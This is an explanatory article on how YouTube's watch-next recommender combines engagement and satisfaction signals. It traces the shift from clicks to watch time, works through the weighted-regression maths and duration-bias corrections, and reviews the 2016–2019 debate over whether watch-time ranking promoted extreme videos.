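# Multitask ranking for watch-next video recommendations: how engagement and satisfaction signals are combined, and what they can reward

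## How a video recommender chooses, and what it can measure

A watch-next recommender decides which videos a service offers to someone who is already watching one. On YouTube, these videos appear in the watch-next panel, a ranked list shown with the player that the company also calls "Up Next". Such systems predict how a viewer would respond to each of several hundred videos, including whether they would click, how long they would watch and whether they would press "like". They then combine the predictions into a single score for each video and rank the videos by score. None of these responses is quite the same as being glad to have watched something, let alone being better informed by it. The choice of responses, and of the formula that combines them, has therefore become a matter of public argument as well as engineering. Critics say such scores favour sensational or extreme videos, and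 YouTube disputes this.

YouTube's catalogue is far too large for anyone to browse. In December 2025, the research firm Omdia estimated that it held 29 billion videos and that the least-watched 99 per cent of them accounted for 9 per cent of viewing time, according to ICTbusiness' *YouTube reaches 29 billion videos as music and Shorts dominate viewing*.

### From the catalogue to one list

When someone opens a video, the service has to fill the watch-next panel at once, but a model thorough enough to judge each video well is too slow to run over billions of them. The usual solution is to split the work into two stages. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes YouTube's version.

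Candidate generation comes first and cuts the catalogue to a few hundred videos. The 2019 system pooled the results of several fairly simple methods. One matched the topic of the current video, another looked up videos that people often watched with it, and another used the viewer's history. For the sourdough viewer, the pool might hold other bread recipes, a review of cast-iron pots, and highlights from the football team they have been following all week. More recently, YouTube has added a language model to this stage. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Google's Gemini adapted for this purpose. The model takes in the current video and the viewer's recent watches (roughly the last hundred in the watch-next experiments), and generates short codes that each stand for a video in the catalogue.

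Ranking then puts the candidates in order. A larger model predicts several viewer responses at once from what the system knows about each candidate, the current video and the viewer, including device, time of day and location. A combination function, which may be a simple formula or another model, turns the predictions into one score per candidate. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2024) adds a last step, re-ranking, which adjusts the list as a whole, for instance to avoid filling the panel with nearly identical videos.

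The combination function can change which video ranks first, even when the viewer and the videos stay the same. In an invented example, the model predicts a 10 per cent chance that the viewer will click a clip with a lurid title, and three minutes of viewing if they do. For a full baking lesson, it predicts a 4 per cent chance of a click and twelve minutes of viewing. If the score counts only clicks, the clip ranks first. If the score multiplies the two predictions, the lesson ranks first, with 0.48 expected minutes against 0.3 for the clip.

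The ranking formula is only part of the system's objective. Candidate generation has its own objectives, and ranking cannot select a video that candidate generation has left out. He and colleagues trained their model to reproduce videos that people had clicked, and used a handcrafted reward to decide which of those clicks to learn from.

### The panel, the homepage and their share of viewing

YouTube also recommends videos elsewhere, chiefly on the homepage. YouTube's help page *How YouTube recommendations work* gives the video now playing as the main signal for what to play next, and watch history as the main signal for the homepage. If a viewer with little earlier history turns watch history off, the homepage shows only a search bar and a menu, but the watch-next panel can still use the current video. The panel also has to serve people who reached that video in very different ways, such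 as through a search or from the homepage.

The most commonly quoted figure for how much YouTube viewing comes from recommendations dates from January 2018. Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, said at a trade show that recommendations drove 70 per cent of watch time, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Says 70% Of All Watch Time Is Driven By Its Own Recommendations* (2018). CBS News, in *CES: YouTube's AI is the puppetmaster over what you watch*, reported the figure from the same talk as "more than 75 percent". Both figures cover recommendations across the site, and neither is broken down to show the watch-next panel's share. In a later post on the YouTube blog, Cristos Goodrow, who had spent over a decade building the system, gave no percentage and said only that recommendations drive more viewing than subscriptions or search.

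The closest recent figure comes from a 2026 study by Metricool, a marketing-software firm, which found that 61 per cent of organic views came from the feed of Shorts, YouTube's short vertical videos, and 9 per cent from search, according to EMARKETER's *YouTube discovery rises as shorter attention cuts ad potential*. The study counted views, so a few seconds of a Short can count as much as an hour-long lecture. In a survey by the Pew Research Center (2018), 81 per cent of YouTube users said they at least occasionally watched suggested videos, but only 15 per cent said they did so regularly. Both sets of figures can be right, since heavy users account for a disproportionate share of the hours watched and people may not think of the homepage as a suggestion. Recommendations seem to drive a large part of viewing on YouTube, but no current percentage for the watch-next panel appears to be public.

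### Learning from logs

The model is trained to make its predictions using logs, which record what the service showed, to whom, in which position, and what the person did next. Each log entry becomes a training example that pairs details of the viewer, context and video with the outcome, such as a click, four minutes of watching and no like. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring its predictions closer to the recorded outcomes. The model can then estimate the chance that a viewer will click on a video they have never been shown.

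*Learned Cross-Task Relationships in Multi-Task Models* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that YouTube's recommenders produce billions or more training examples daily. Each model trains on several weeks of examples, and the engineers set aside 1 per cent to check its accuracy. These are multitask models, in which one network makes several predictions from shared internal layers. Each viewer response the network predicts is called a task, and the output layer that produces the prediction is called a head.

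Logs are biased because they record outcomes only for videos that an earlier version of the system selected, and because people click on the top item partly due to its position. Zhao and colleagues warn that a model trained on such data reproduces the earlier system's biases and passes them on, creating a feedback loop. Even a perfectly accurate model of this kind would only predict what people do when the service shows them a video, because the data doesn't record whether they were right to do it.

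### Engagement signals and satisfaction signals

Zhao and colleagues sort the responses into two groups. Engagement signals, such as clicks and watch time, show use. Satisfaction signals, such as likes, dismissals and ratings, are those the engineers take as signs of approval or disapproval. This division is a convention, and a YouTube leaflet for the public uses three groups instead, with clicks under "appeal", viewing time under "engagement", and likes and surveys under "satisfaction".

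Clicks are the most plentiful signal, because every video on the screen yields an outcome, clicked or not. But viewers click before seeing the video, so a click records their reaction to its title and thumbnail. Goodrow gives the example of a tennis fan who wants highlights of a Wimbledon match and clicks on one promising thumbnail after another, but finds only people in their bedrooms talking about it. The log counts each of those clicks as a success, although none led to the highlights.

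Watch time exists for every video that someone opens, and it comes from a person who has at least seen some of the thing. It cannot separate absorption from inertia, however, and it depends on how one counts. When He and colleagues compared their language model with the older candidate generator, viewers of long-form videos spent only 0.72 times as many minutes on each video it had suggested, yet watched 1.32 times as large a fraction of it. Going by minutes the new model did worse, and going by completion it did better. (Presumably it was suggesting shorter videos.)

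Likes, dislikes, shares and saves require the viewer to do something extra, and most viewings end without any of them. Their absence is hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues point out that for some videos a click makes a save less likely because the viewer only wants to watch once, which doesn't mean the video is bad. The actions can also mislead. Goodrow mentions people who share everything they watch, including videos they would rate one or two stars.

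A viewer can mark a video "Not interested" or tell YouTube to stop recommending a channel. These dismissals are among the most direct signals of disapproval, but the viewer has to know that the button exists, and *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) reports that 44 per cent of 300 American adults surveyed did not know it existed. The absence of a dismissal is therefore very weak evidence that a recommendation was welcome.

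Survey answers come closest to the viewer's own judgement, because viewers say what they thought of a video after watching it. YouTube asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and uses the answers to define what it calls valued watch time. But Zhao and colleagues note that surveying people costs too much to match the volume of logged data. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a large survey programme inside Facebook's video feeds that collects thousands of answers a day, compared with YouTube's billions of logged examples.

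Even a few thousand survey answers can show how inaccurate the more plentiful signals are. Meta asked viewers how well a video matched their interests and compared their answers with the rules of thumb it had been using to infer those interests. By Meta's account, the rules had a precision of 48.3 per cent, meaning that viewers agreed with fewer than half of the matches the rules had identified. Surveys can also be biased, because the people who answer may differ from those who scroll past, so Meta weights the replies to correct for this.

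### Testing a change

Engineers usually run an A/B test before they adopt a new model or formula. They give the changed system to a randomly chosen set of users, leave a comparable set on the old one, and compare the two. Because users are assigned at random, a difference larger than chance would produce is an effect of the change. Zhang and colleagues write that each group in a YouTube test typically has tens of millions of people, which makes very small effects detectable. In a test on the watch-next panel, their change reduced what they call "low quality impressions" by 0.42 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 0.31 to 0.53). A test with a few thousand users could not distinguish an effect of that size from chance variation.

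The method gives strong evidence about cause, but only for the outcomes that somebody chose to measure and the weeks that the test ran. A better watch-next panel might only draw viewing away from the homepage, so Zhang and colleagues count effects across all of YouTube. They do not publish the exact definitions of their measures, so an outside reader can see that "low quality impressions" fell but cannot tell exactly what was counted as one.

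### Proxies, and what they can miss

Every signal above is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of what its makers want, because their actual goal is too vague or impractical to measure. A rough proxy can still be useful if raising it tends to advance the goal. Proxy failure occurs when raising the proxy no longer advances the goal, or sets it back. People often call this Goodhart's law.

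For example, the manager of a telephone helpline wants customers' problems solved but cannot easily measure that. The manager notices that the best staff handle the most calls per hour, and starts paying by the call. Staff learn to hang up early or pass difficult callers to another department, and the callers ring back, which adds to the count. Calls per hour is then no longer a fair sign of good work, because staff are paid to raise it.

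When critics say that a recommender's proxy has failed, they may have any of three different targets in mind.

What a viewer watches can differ from what they want on reflection. Goodrow describes staying up late watching random videos when he would rather have used the time to learn a language or improve his cooking. Surveys help because viewers can, in principle, judge this for themselves, but only in part, since a rating given as the video ends may not match the same person's view the next morning.

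A viewer's approval also doesn't show whether a video is true. Someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, as Goodrow concedes, but YouTube still does not want to recommend it. More surveys or more honest answers would not fix this, because the respondents believe what they have seen.

The last is the effect on other people. A video can be accurate, and its viewers can endorse it on reflection, but it can still harm someone who never watched it, for example by giving out a private person's home address. Viewer signals and ordinary A/B tests provide almost no information about such harm. If a new recommender makes public life a little angrier, it affects users on the old and new systems alike, so comparing the two groups doesn't reveal the harm.

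YouTube's guidance for video makers gives its algorithm two goals, to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to "maximize long-term viewer satisfaction". Both goals concern the viewer, and YouTube handles truth and harm to others separately. Human evaluators assess videos for inaccuracy, intolerance and the potential to cause harm, among other things, and YouTube trains classifiers to reproduce their judgments across the site. The system then demotes videos the classifiers mark as borderline content, YouTube's term for videos that come close to breaking its rules without breaking them, even when those videos do well with viewers.

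## From clicks to watch time, 2008 to 2016

When YouTube started work on recommendations in 2008, it ranked videos by popularity and showed everybody the same "Trending" page. Someone who mostly watched cooking videos got sport and music because those had the most views. Goodrow recalls on the YouTube blog that few people watched the videos on the page, and that most viewing came from searches or links on other sites. Even without anyone gaming it, ranking by popularity failed because it ignored who was watching.

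YouTube then turned to clicks, which people did game. When Goodrow took over search and recommendations in early 2011, the team put views above everything else. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015) reports that the engineers set a machine-learning system to maximise clicks and the view count shot up. Then they noticed that people were hopping from one video to the next instead of finishing long ones. Some, like the tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights, were clicking on misleading thumbnails. Each one they tried added another view, so failed searches raised the view count.

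### The Reply Girls

In July 2011 a woman in Canada started a YouTube channel called thereplygirl, and within months a handful of others were using her method, which Eördögh describes in *YouTube or boob tube?*, a 2012 report for the Daily Dot. YouTube let people post a video in reply to a popular one, and the reply could appear among the "related videos" beside the player, the forerunner of the watch-next panel. The Reply Girls copied all of the popular video's tags (keywords the uploader adds to describe it) to get onto that list, and used thumbnails that showed their cleavage to attract clicks. What they said often made little sense, and some had clearly not watched the video they were replying to.

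Each Reply Girl posted between five and fifteen such videos a day. The original channel had passed 12 million views, and another, MeganSpeaks, had 36 million. Many of the women earned a share of advertising revenue through YouTube's Partner Program. They seem to have copied tags almost automatically. When Yogscast, a popular team of video-game commentators, replaced the tags on one of its videos with a complaint about people who copied tags, the Reply Girls copied the complaint.

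In two-stage recommender terms, the copied tags made a video a candidate, and the thumbnail then moved it up the ranking. These videos got far more dislikes than usual but kept appearing.

The women received a lot of abuse, including death threats. Thereplygirl asked her critics, "If you don't like my videos, why do you watch them?" Click counts could not show whether they had watched, because the log recorded the same click whether a viewer stayed to the end or left after four seconds.

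Goodrow, then an engineering director, explained YouTube's reasoning that spring in an interview with On the Media, a radio programme from WNYC Studios. His team had just reordered the recommendations to favour videos people watched over videos they only clicked on. He said the change was "not just in reaction" to the Reply Girls, and that work on it had begun the year before. He compared the old method to a camera shop where the assistant recommends whatever sells most, and the new one to a shop where customers come back and say how much they liked the camera.

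The comparison flatters watch time. Customers who come back give an opinion, whereas YouTube was timing how long they kept the camera switched on.

### The 2012 switch

In *Stretch*, a chapter of John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters* (2018), Wojcicki and Goodrow date the proposal to September 2011, when Goodrow emailed YouTube's leaders under the subject line "Watch time, and only watch time". This fits what Goodrow had said earlier about the timing. The email came two months after thereplygirl opened and several months before the public row, so the Reply Girls were probably a vivid example of a problem that YouTube's engineers already knew about.

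His colleagues had reasons to resist. Google's search engine tries to send people to their destination as fast as possible, so many at Google saw a service that held on to its visitors as a failure. The change would also reduce views, by which both YouTube and its video makers judged themselves. Revenue would fall too, at least at first, because advertisements ran only before videos and people would start fewer of them.

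Goodrow made his case with a hypothetical viewer who searches YouTube for how to tie a bow tie. One video teaches it in a minute. Another is ten minutes long and full of jokes, and the viewer may still be unable to tie one at the end. The search engineers wanted the first video at the top of the results, while Goodrow wanted the second. He argued that someone who watches seven minutes of the long video, or even two, is "by definition" happier than someone who watches all of the short one. But if watch time measures happiness by definition, no observation could show that a viewer watched longer and was less happy.

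Goodrow took six months to win the argument. In March 2012, YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* told video makers that engagement, particularly time watched, would become the leading indicator, although clicks would still count. YouTube made the switch on 15 March, and views fell by about 20 per cent in a day. Goodrow told Business Insider that he alternated between pride and panic until the figures showed that as many people were visiting as before and were watching for longer. Some video makers phoned to say that YouTube must be broken, and one who had quit his job to make what Goodrow calls misleading videos complained that he would have to go back to work.

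The fall in views suggests that about a fifth of them had depended on how YouTube ordered its lists, since the visitors and the catalogue were much the same the day before. It doesn't show that viewers were better off. The rise in watch time doesn't show this either, because the system was now choosing videos to increase it. In a post later that year, YouTube reasoned that people who watch more must be happier with what they have found, but this assumes that more watch time means more satisfaction.

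According to the same post, YouTube wanted to suggest videos that lengthened the viewer's whole visit, including what they watched after the suggested video. Later in 2012, YouTube also began adjusting its search results for watch time, which brought search closer to Goodrow's position in the bow-tie argument.

### A billion hours a day

In November 2012 YouTube's leaders set a company goal of one billion hours of watch time a day by the end of 2016, ten times the level at the time. According to The Information, managers told staff that the goal mattered more than other measures, including revenue. Reaching it in four years required growth of about 78 per cent a year, but in 2015 YouTube reported growth of 50 per cent. When Susan Wojcicki became chief executive in February 2014, Goodrow told her that they were behind. He had promised to resign if they missed the date. YouTube met the goal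 in 2016, as Goodrow announced the next year in *You know what's cool?*.

Once the goal was in place, he writes in the book, YouTube never made a change without measuring its effect on watch time, though it sometimes accepted a loss. At one point it stopped recommending tabloid-style videos, such as one called "World's Worst Parents" whose thumbnail showed a baby in a pot on a stove. Three weeks later, the policy had reduced watch time by half a per cent. After three months, watch time had risen above its old level, which Wojcicki and Goodrow attributed to people finding more satisfying things to watch. A team that judged the policy only by its effect on watch time after three weeks would have reversed it.

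### How the 2016 model predicts watch time

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) is the fullest public description of a YouTube ranker from these years. The model ranks videos by expected watch time per impression, where an impression is one showing of one video to one viewer. Covington, Adams and Sargin reject ranking by click rate because it often promotes deceptive videos that viewers don't finish. The live score was generally a simple function of expected watch time per impression, and the engineers kept adjusting that function in A/B tests.

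The expected watch time of an impression is the chance of a click multiplied by the expected minutes watched after a click. A system could predict the two separately and multiply them, as in the earlier baking lesson example. The 2016 model estimates the product directly with a single head, using a modified form of logistic regression.

Ordinary logistic regression estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, here whether the viewer clicks. The network computes a number x for each impression, and the formula 1/(1 + e^−x) turns x into a probability p. The odds of a click are p/(1 − p), which equals e^x. In ordinary training, every impression in the log has the same weight. Covington and his colleagues kept a weight of 1 for impressions without a click, but gave each impression with a click a weight equal to the time the viewer then spent watching. A click that led to ten minutes of viewing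 therefore counts ten times as much as a click that led to one minute.

To see what this does, take a group of N impressions that look identical to the model, so that it must give them all the same p. Suppose that k of them led to clicks and that the viewing after those clicks came to T minutes in total. Training looks for the p that makes this weighted error as small as possible:

−T log p − (N − k) log(1 − p)

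The error is smallest where its slope is zero, which is where T/p = (N − k)/(1 − p). Rearranged, that gives:

p/(1 − p) = T/(N − k)

The left-hand side is the odds. The engineers want T/N, the minutes watched per impression. The odds differ only in leaving the clicked impressions out of the denominator, which makes little difference when clicks are rare. If P is the click rate, k/N, the odds are too high by a factor of 1/(1 − P), or roughly 1 + P when P is small.

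Suppose YouTube shows a video 1,000 times and gets 20 clicks, and those viewers watch for an average of five minutes, or 100 minutes in total. With each click weighted by minutes watched, the odds are 100/980, or about 0.102. The actual watch time per impression is 100/1,000, or 0.100 minutes, so the model's estimate is about 2 per cent too high. Without the weights, the odds would be 20/980, or about 0.020, and would reflect clicks alone. When the system ranks live candidates, it uses the odds, e^x, as its estimate of watch time, without converting them to a probability.

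The approximation becomes inaccurate when clicks are common. A tutorial, *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression*, tests it on simulated data. At a click rate of 0.1 per cent, the estimate and the true value are both 0.058. At 50 per cent, the estimate is 12.6, double the true value of 6.3, as the formula predicts.

Errors of this kind can also change the order of the list. If one video has a 30 per cent click rate and one minute of viewing per click, and another has a 5 per cent click rate and seven minutes per click, the second earns more viewing per impression, 0.35 minutes against 0.30. But the odds are 0.43 for the first and 0.37 for the second, so the model wrongly ranks the first video, which has the more clickable thumbnail, above the second. This doesn't matter much on a page where viewers ignore nearly everything they see, because click rates there are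 so low.

### Inputs and offline results

The ranker used hundreds of inputs. The most informative ones described the viewer's history with similar videos, such as how many videos they had watched from the same channel and when they had last watched one on the same topic. The system also tracked which videos it had already shown, so if a viewer had recently passed over one, the model tended to rank it lower the next time the page loaded.

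Covington and colleagues tested versions of the network on data from the day after the training period. Each version scored pairs of videos that one viewer had been shown on the same page, one clicked and one not. If the unclicked video scored higher, they counted all the time the viewer had spent watching the clicked one as mispredicted. The error rate was the mispredicted share of total watch time, so random guessing would give a rate of about 50 per cent.

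A model with no hidden layers had an error rate of 41.6 per cent. Hidden layers are intermediate layers that let a network combine its inputs in complicated ways. Adding one layer of 1,024 units reduced the error to 35.8 per cent, and using three layers of 1,024, 512 and 256 units reduced it to 34.6 per cent, though the third layer accounted for only 0.1 of a percentage point. When the engineers kept the three layers but gave clicked and unclicked impressions equal weight, the error rose by 4.1 per cent, so the weighting helped the model predict watch time.

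Even the best version got the order wrong for about a third of watch time, which suggests that clicks are hard to predict. The test also relied on the assumption that minutes watched were the right thing to predict, so half an hour that a viewer regretted counted thirty times as much as a useful minute spent learning to tie a bow tie.

### Longer videos and padding

From 2016 onwards critics accused watch-time ranking of favouring extreme videos. Its tendency to favour longer videos is easier to establish, because much of it follows from arithmetic. A one-minute video can add at most one minute of watch time per click, unless people replay it. If 10 per cent of the viewers who are shown it click and all of them watch to the end, it averages 0.10 minutes per impression. A ten-minute video that 6 per cent click on and abandon after two minutes averages 0.12, so it ranks higher. YouTube's broader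 aim of lengthening the whole visit could in principle help the short video, if its satisfied viewers stayed to watch something else, but the 2016 formula does not count that later viewing.

In its 2012 post, YouTube said that some video makers were already making their videos longer to collect more watch time, while others were making them shorter so that viewers would finish a larger share. It advised against both, and pointed out that a comedy sketch loses its audience if it drags on. Extra minutes add no watch time if people leave before reaching them, but a video maker who can keep people watching for eight minutes has little reason to make a three-minute video.

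Some years later, Digiday's *Creators are making longer videos to cater to the YouTube algorithm* quoted an executive at one video network who put the ideal video length at 10 to 16 minutes. Another network aimed for 7 to 12. Ranking may not have been the only reason to make longer videos, because longer viewing also gave YouTube more chances to show ads, and creators shared the revenue.

### Duration bias and one correction

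A model trained on watch time can recommend long videos more than their extra watch time justifies. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (Zhan, Pei and colleagues, 2022) studied this at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app that then had over 320 million daily users. The paper separates two effects of a video's length. People spend more time on longer videos, other things being equal, and a model should learn that. But length also affects which videos the system shows, which feeds back into training. Long videos get more impressions and so supply more of the training data, and under the 2016 method their clicks also carry larger weights.

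Over eleven months, impressions on Kuaishou shifted steadily towards longer videos. Zhan and colleagues blame the goal of maximising watch time. The trend fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, since people may also have been uploading longer videos.

Their correction compares each viewing with viewings of other videos of similar length. They sort the training data by video duration into groups of equal size, thirty in the version they tested live. Within each group, they replace the watch time with its quantile, meaning the share of viewings in that group that were no longer than this one. A single model learns to predict the quantile. To rank videos, the system converts each predicted quantile back into seconds, based on videos of that length, and ranks by seconds.

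For example, someone might watch 18 seconds of a 20-second clip and 40 seconds of a five-minute video. The 18 seconds might be longer than 80 per cent of viewings of such short clips, while the 40 seconds might be longer than only 30 per cent of viewings of five-minute videos. The model now learns from 0.8 and 0.3, which mark the clip as a good match for this viewer and the longer video as a poor one. Raw watch time would have favoured the longer video.

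In a live test that gave each method 5 per cent of users (more than 15 million people), the correction raised total watch time by 0.75 per cent over a model that predicted seconds directly. An adapted version of YouTube's 2016 method raised it by 0.18 per cent. The correction's gain was large compared with Kuaishou's typical improvement of about 0.1 per cent, though the test lasted only 24 hours. Likes, follows, shares and comments showed no significant change.

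The correction removes a distortion in the prediction but does not change the objective. In the example, the last step converts the clip's 0.8 back into 18 seconds and the five-minute video's 0.3 back into 40. The five-minute video still ranks first because its predicted watch time is longer, even though the scores of 0.8 and 0.3 indicate that the viewer would like the clip better.

A more recent method from ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, ranks by the relative score itself. *Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares each viewing with other people's viewings of the same video, and with the same person's viewings of other videos of similar length. In a live test, the combined score raised the number of videos people finished by 1.1 per cent and watch time by 0.3 per cent. The comparison within each video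 gives every video an average score of one half, so with this comparison alone, a video that nearly everyone enjoys scores no higher on average than one that nearly everyone abandons. The comparison within each person's history can restore some of that difference.

### Habitual viewing

None of these corrections addresses habitual viewing, which looks the same as real interest when measured by watch time. If someone puts on the same channel every evening, the log will show many long viewings of that channel. The 2016 ranker relied heavily on this kind of history, so it would predict another long viewing and usually be right.

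YouTube's engineers were still working on a version of this problem a decade later. *Learning to Alleviate Familiarity Bias in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a correction now used for several models that predict viewer satisfaction. The correction groups recommendations by familiarity, using signals such as how often and how recently the viewer has watched, and learns an adjustment for each group. It shifted some of the share of watch time from familiar videos to new ones, while total watch time held steady or rose slightly. At least some familiar videos had therefore been ranked too high, even if the only goal was to maximize watch time.

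## The charge that watch time favours extreme videos, 2016 to 2019

Ranking by watch time worked against the Reply Girls because few people wanted to finish their videos, but it gave no protection against videos that people finished because they were frightened or enraged. Between 2016 and 2019, a former YouTube engineer, a sociologist and several newsrooms accused YouTube of steering people towards such videos. They used the word "extreme" loosely, applying it to white nationalism and invented stories about vaccines, but sometimes also to commentary that was merely very partisan.

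### Chaslot and Tufekci

Guillaume Chaslot began working on YouTube's recommendation algorithms in 2010. "Total watch time was what we went for," he told the Columbia Journalism Review. He told KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, that these algorithms were promoting videos claiming that the earth is flat or that vaccines cause illness. He wanted to build a system to show people videos outside their usual viewing. By his account, his manager discouraged the project, he carried on with it, and YouTube fired him soon afterwards.

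In a 2018 interview with O'Reilly, a technology publisher, Chaslot argued that this goal led to extreme videos. Ranking by watch time favours any video that holds attention for a long time, and he believed extreme videos were good at that. He added that videos accusing the media of lying gain further watch time because viewers who believe them stop going to other outlets and spend the time on YouTube instead.

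The argument about distrust fits YouTube's published ranker less well than the simpler one about attention. The 2016 model credited a video only with the minutes people spent watching it, so a video would get no direct credit if it led someone to give up the evening news and watch more YouTube for the next six months. Those extra hours could affect the model indirectly, by filling the viewer's history with similar videos, and might show up in A/B tests that ran long enough.

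Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist then at the University of North Carolina, came to a similar view by using the site. In a New York Times essay of March 2018, she wrote that during the 2016 American election YouTube kept suggesting videos more extreme than the political ones she had looked for. Morris reports in *How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism* (2018) that left-wing topics led to left-wing conspiracy theories and conservative topics to conservative ones, but calls the exercise unscientific. *Sociologist Zeynep Tufekci says YouTube is an engine for radicalization* (Ingram, 2018) quotes her comparing YouTube to a restaurant that keeps bringing sugary, fatty food. The diners' tastes adjust, they want more of it, and the managers say they are only serving what people ask for.

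Chaslot's account doesn't depend on viewers' tastes changing. When tastes are fixed, a recommender can only find people who would have liked extreme videos anyway, but it helps create the demand it then measures if tastes shift.

Taken together, the two accounts describe a loop:

1. Extreme videos hold some people's attention for longer than ordinary ones do.
2. The model learns this from the logs.
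3. The watch-next panel offers such videos more often, including to people who never looked for them.
4. Viewers get used to them and want stronger ones, while video makers notice what does well and supply more.

The new viewing then enters the logs, and the loop repeats. By 2019 critics had reasonable evidence for some of these steps and almost none for others.

### Attention near the line

The clearest public evidence that extreme material attracts engagement came from another company, Facebook. In a November 2018 note, which Facebook (2020) later sent to Dutch officials, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg described company research suggesting that the closer a post comes to breaking the site's rules, the more people engage with it on average, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

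Zuckerberg wrote that the pattern held in almost every category of content. Photographs that stopped just short of nudity got more engagement, and so did offensive posts that stopped just short of hate speech. He argued that stricter rules would not help, because engagement would rise again near the new limit. His remedy was to show a post to fewer people the closer it came to breaking the rules. This removes the incentive only if the smaller audience offsets the extra engagement per viewer. For example, if a post near the limit draws one and a half times as much engagement from each viewer, Facebook must cut its audience by at least a third so that the author gains no engagement by approaching the limit.

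The note describes the curve without giving figures. Engagement on Facebook also includes comments, which people often write to object to something, unlike watching a video for twenty minutes. Still, Zuckerberg was admitting something that embarrassed his own company, which makes the finding more credible than a denial would have been.

YouTube denied the charge. Neal Mohan told the New York Times in March 2019 that extreme content did not produce more engagement or watch time than other kinds. The next month, a spokesperson said such content generally "does not perform well", according to Gizmodo's *YouTube Says 'Extreme' Videos Don't Do Well*. In his 2021 post on the YouTube blog, Goodrow wrote that the company had seen no evidence that borderline content was more engaging on average. As an example, he said people had uploaded far more videos claiming the earth is flat than videos saying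 it is round, but the flat-earth videos got far fewer views on average.

Views per video are a poor measure of engagement because they depend on how often YouTube recommends the video. By 2021, YouTube had been demoting flat-earth videos for two years. Also, few people who think the earth is round make videos about it, so the round-earth videos that exist may be popular science films with large audiences.

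Average watch time can also fail to show what a personalised ranker recommends to individual viewers. Suppose YouTube shows a conspiracy video and a news report to the same 100 people. All of them watch the news report for three minutes. Ninety-eight watch the conspiracy video for one minute, and two watch it for forty. The conspiracy video averages 1.78 minutes, well below the news report. But the ranker predicts separately for each viewer, and once it has enough history it will put conspiracy videos at the top for those two people. Goodrow adds that, in surveys, borderline content satisfies only a very small portion of viewers, which is what one would expect if a small group watched a great deal of it.

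Some evidence suggested that far-right videos had a fairly large audience. Bloomberg reported in April 2019 that a YouTube employee had created an internal category for the "alt-right", a loose far-right movement, in early 2018, and that it ranked among the site's most popular, along with music, sports and gaming. A category can be popular because it contains many videos or is broadly defined, so the ranking doesn't prove that each video held attention unusually well. But the ranking is hard to reconcile with the claim that extreme content does badly.

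Mohan also argued that YouTube's systems could not be favouring extreme videos, because they did not use extremity as a signal. But a model can learn to favour such videos without that signal. It can learn that someone likes long videos about locomotives without an input labelled "trains", because its inputs include which channels that person has watched and for how long. If extreme videos hold certain viewers for longer, the same inputs will reflect that too. The model would therefore probably learn the pattern if it existed, although nobody outside YouTube could inspect the model to check.

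### Following the panel

Outsiders could at least record what the panel offered. Chaslot wrote software that searched YouTube for a phrase, recorded the top video in the Up Next list, then moved on to that video's own list, repeating this thousands of times with no viewing history. Between August and November 2016 it collected 8,000 videos, half from searches for "Trump" and half from searches for "Clinton". The Guardian analysed them in early 2018 and found that they were about six times as likely to attack Hillary Clinton as Donald Trump, whichever name the software had searched for first. Dozens contained claims that Clinton had had a breakdown or was hiding an illness.

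Google said it strongly disagreed with the research. The analysis lacks a baseline. If people were uploading and watching many more attacks on Clinton than on Trump that autumn, a recommender with no preference for extreme videos would also have recommended more attacks on Clinton.

Morris reports that the Wall Street Journal reached similar conclusions in February 2018 with a former YouTube engineer's help. YouTube told the paper that it had a harder job than Google's search engine because people make fewer videos than written stories about breaking news. If few reliable videos about an event exist yet, other videos have to fill the panel. This partly explains poor recommendations and is unrelated to watch time.

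BuzzFeed News ran a more systematic press test in January 2019. Its reporters searched for 50 popular news and politics terms, played the top result, and then kept clicking the first Up Next suggestion. They did this 147 times and played 2,221 videos, each time without an account or any history. One chain went from a BBC clip of the politician Nancy Pelosi to videos about QAnon, a conspiracy theory, in ten steps. Another went from a public-television report on the new Congress to a video by an anti-immigration think tank in nine clicks. But other chains ended in magic tricks, professional poker or a series about Dubai airport, and the same search on the same day could lead to either alarming or dull videos.

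BuzzFeed News found little overt ideological bias and concluded that the algorithm was "an engagement monster" instead of a partisan one. The reporters' observations support the lack of consistent bias, but the claim about engagement is a guess, since they saw only the list of recommendations and not the scores that produced it.

In a much larger test for the Pew Research Center, recommendations led instead to longer and more popular videos. *Many Turn to YouTube for Children's Content, News, How-To Lessons* (Smith, Toor and van Kessel, 2018) reports 174,117 runs made in the summer of 2018. Each run started from a video on a popular English-language channel and followed recommendations for four steps, choosing at random from the top five each time. The starting videos averaged 9 minutes 31 seconds and just over 8 million views. By the last step, the averages were nearly 15 minutes and more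 than 40 million views. Of the 50 videos that came up most often, 11 were for children.

Ranking by watch time would tend to produce the increase in length. The increase in popularity doesn't look like a shift towards obscure, extreme videos, although popular videos can be extreme and Smith and colleagues did not measure how extreme the videos were.

These systematic tests all used recommendations for a viewer with no history. They showed that the panel sometimes offered conspiracy theories to people who had not asked for them, but not how often real viewers received or followed such suggestions. Without a viewing history, the tests also could not examine the most serious part of the charge, that YouTube recommends more extreme videos as a viewer's taste for them grows. Researchers began to study that more directly from 2019, using trained accounts and records of real people's viewing.

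### Viewers and video makers

The critics supported the claim that viewers' tastes harden with personal accounts and the restaurant analogy. In Pew's survey, 64 per cent of YouTube users said they at least sometimes came across videos that seemed obviously false or untrue. This confirms that people were seeing such videos, but respondents were reporting videos they had recognised as false and would not have mentioned any that had persuaded them.

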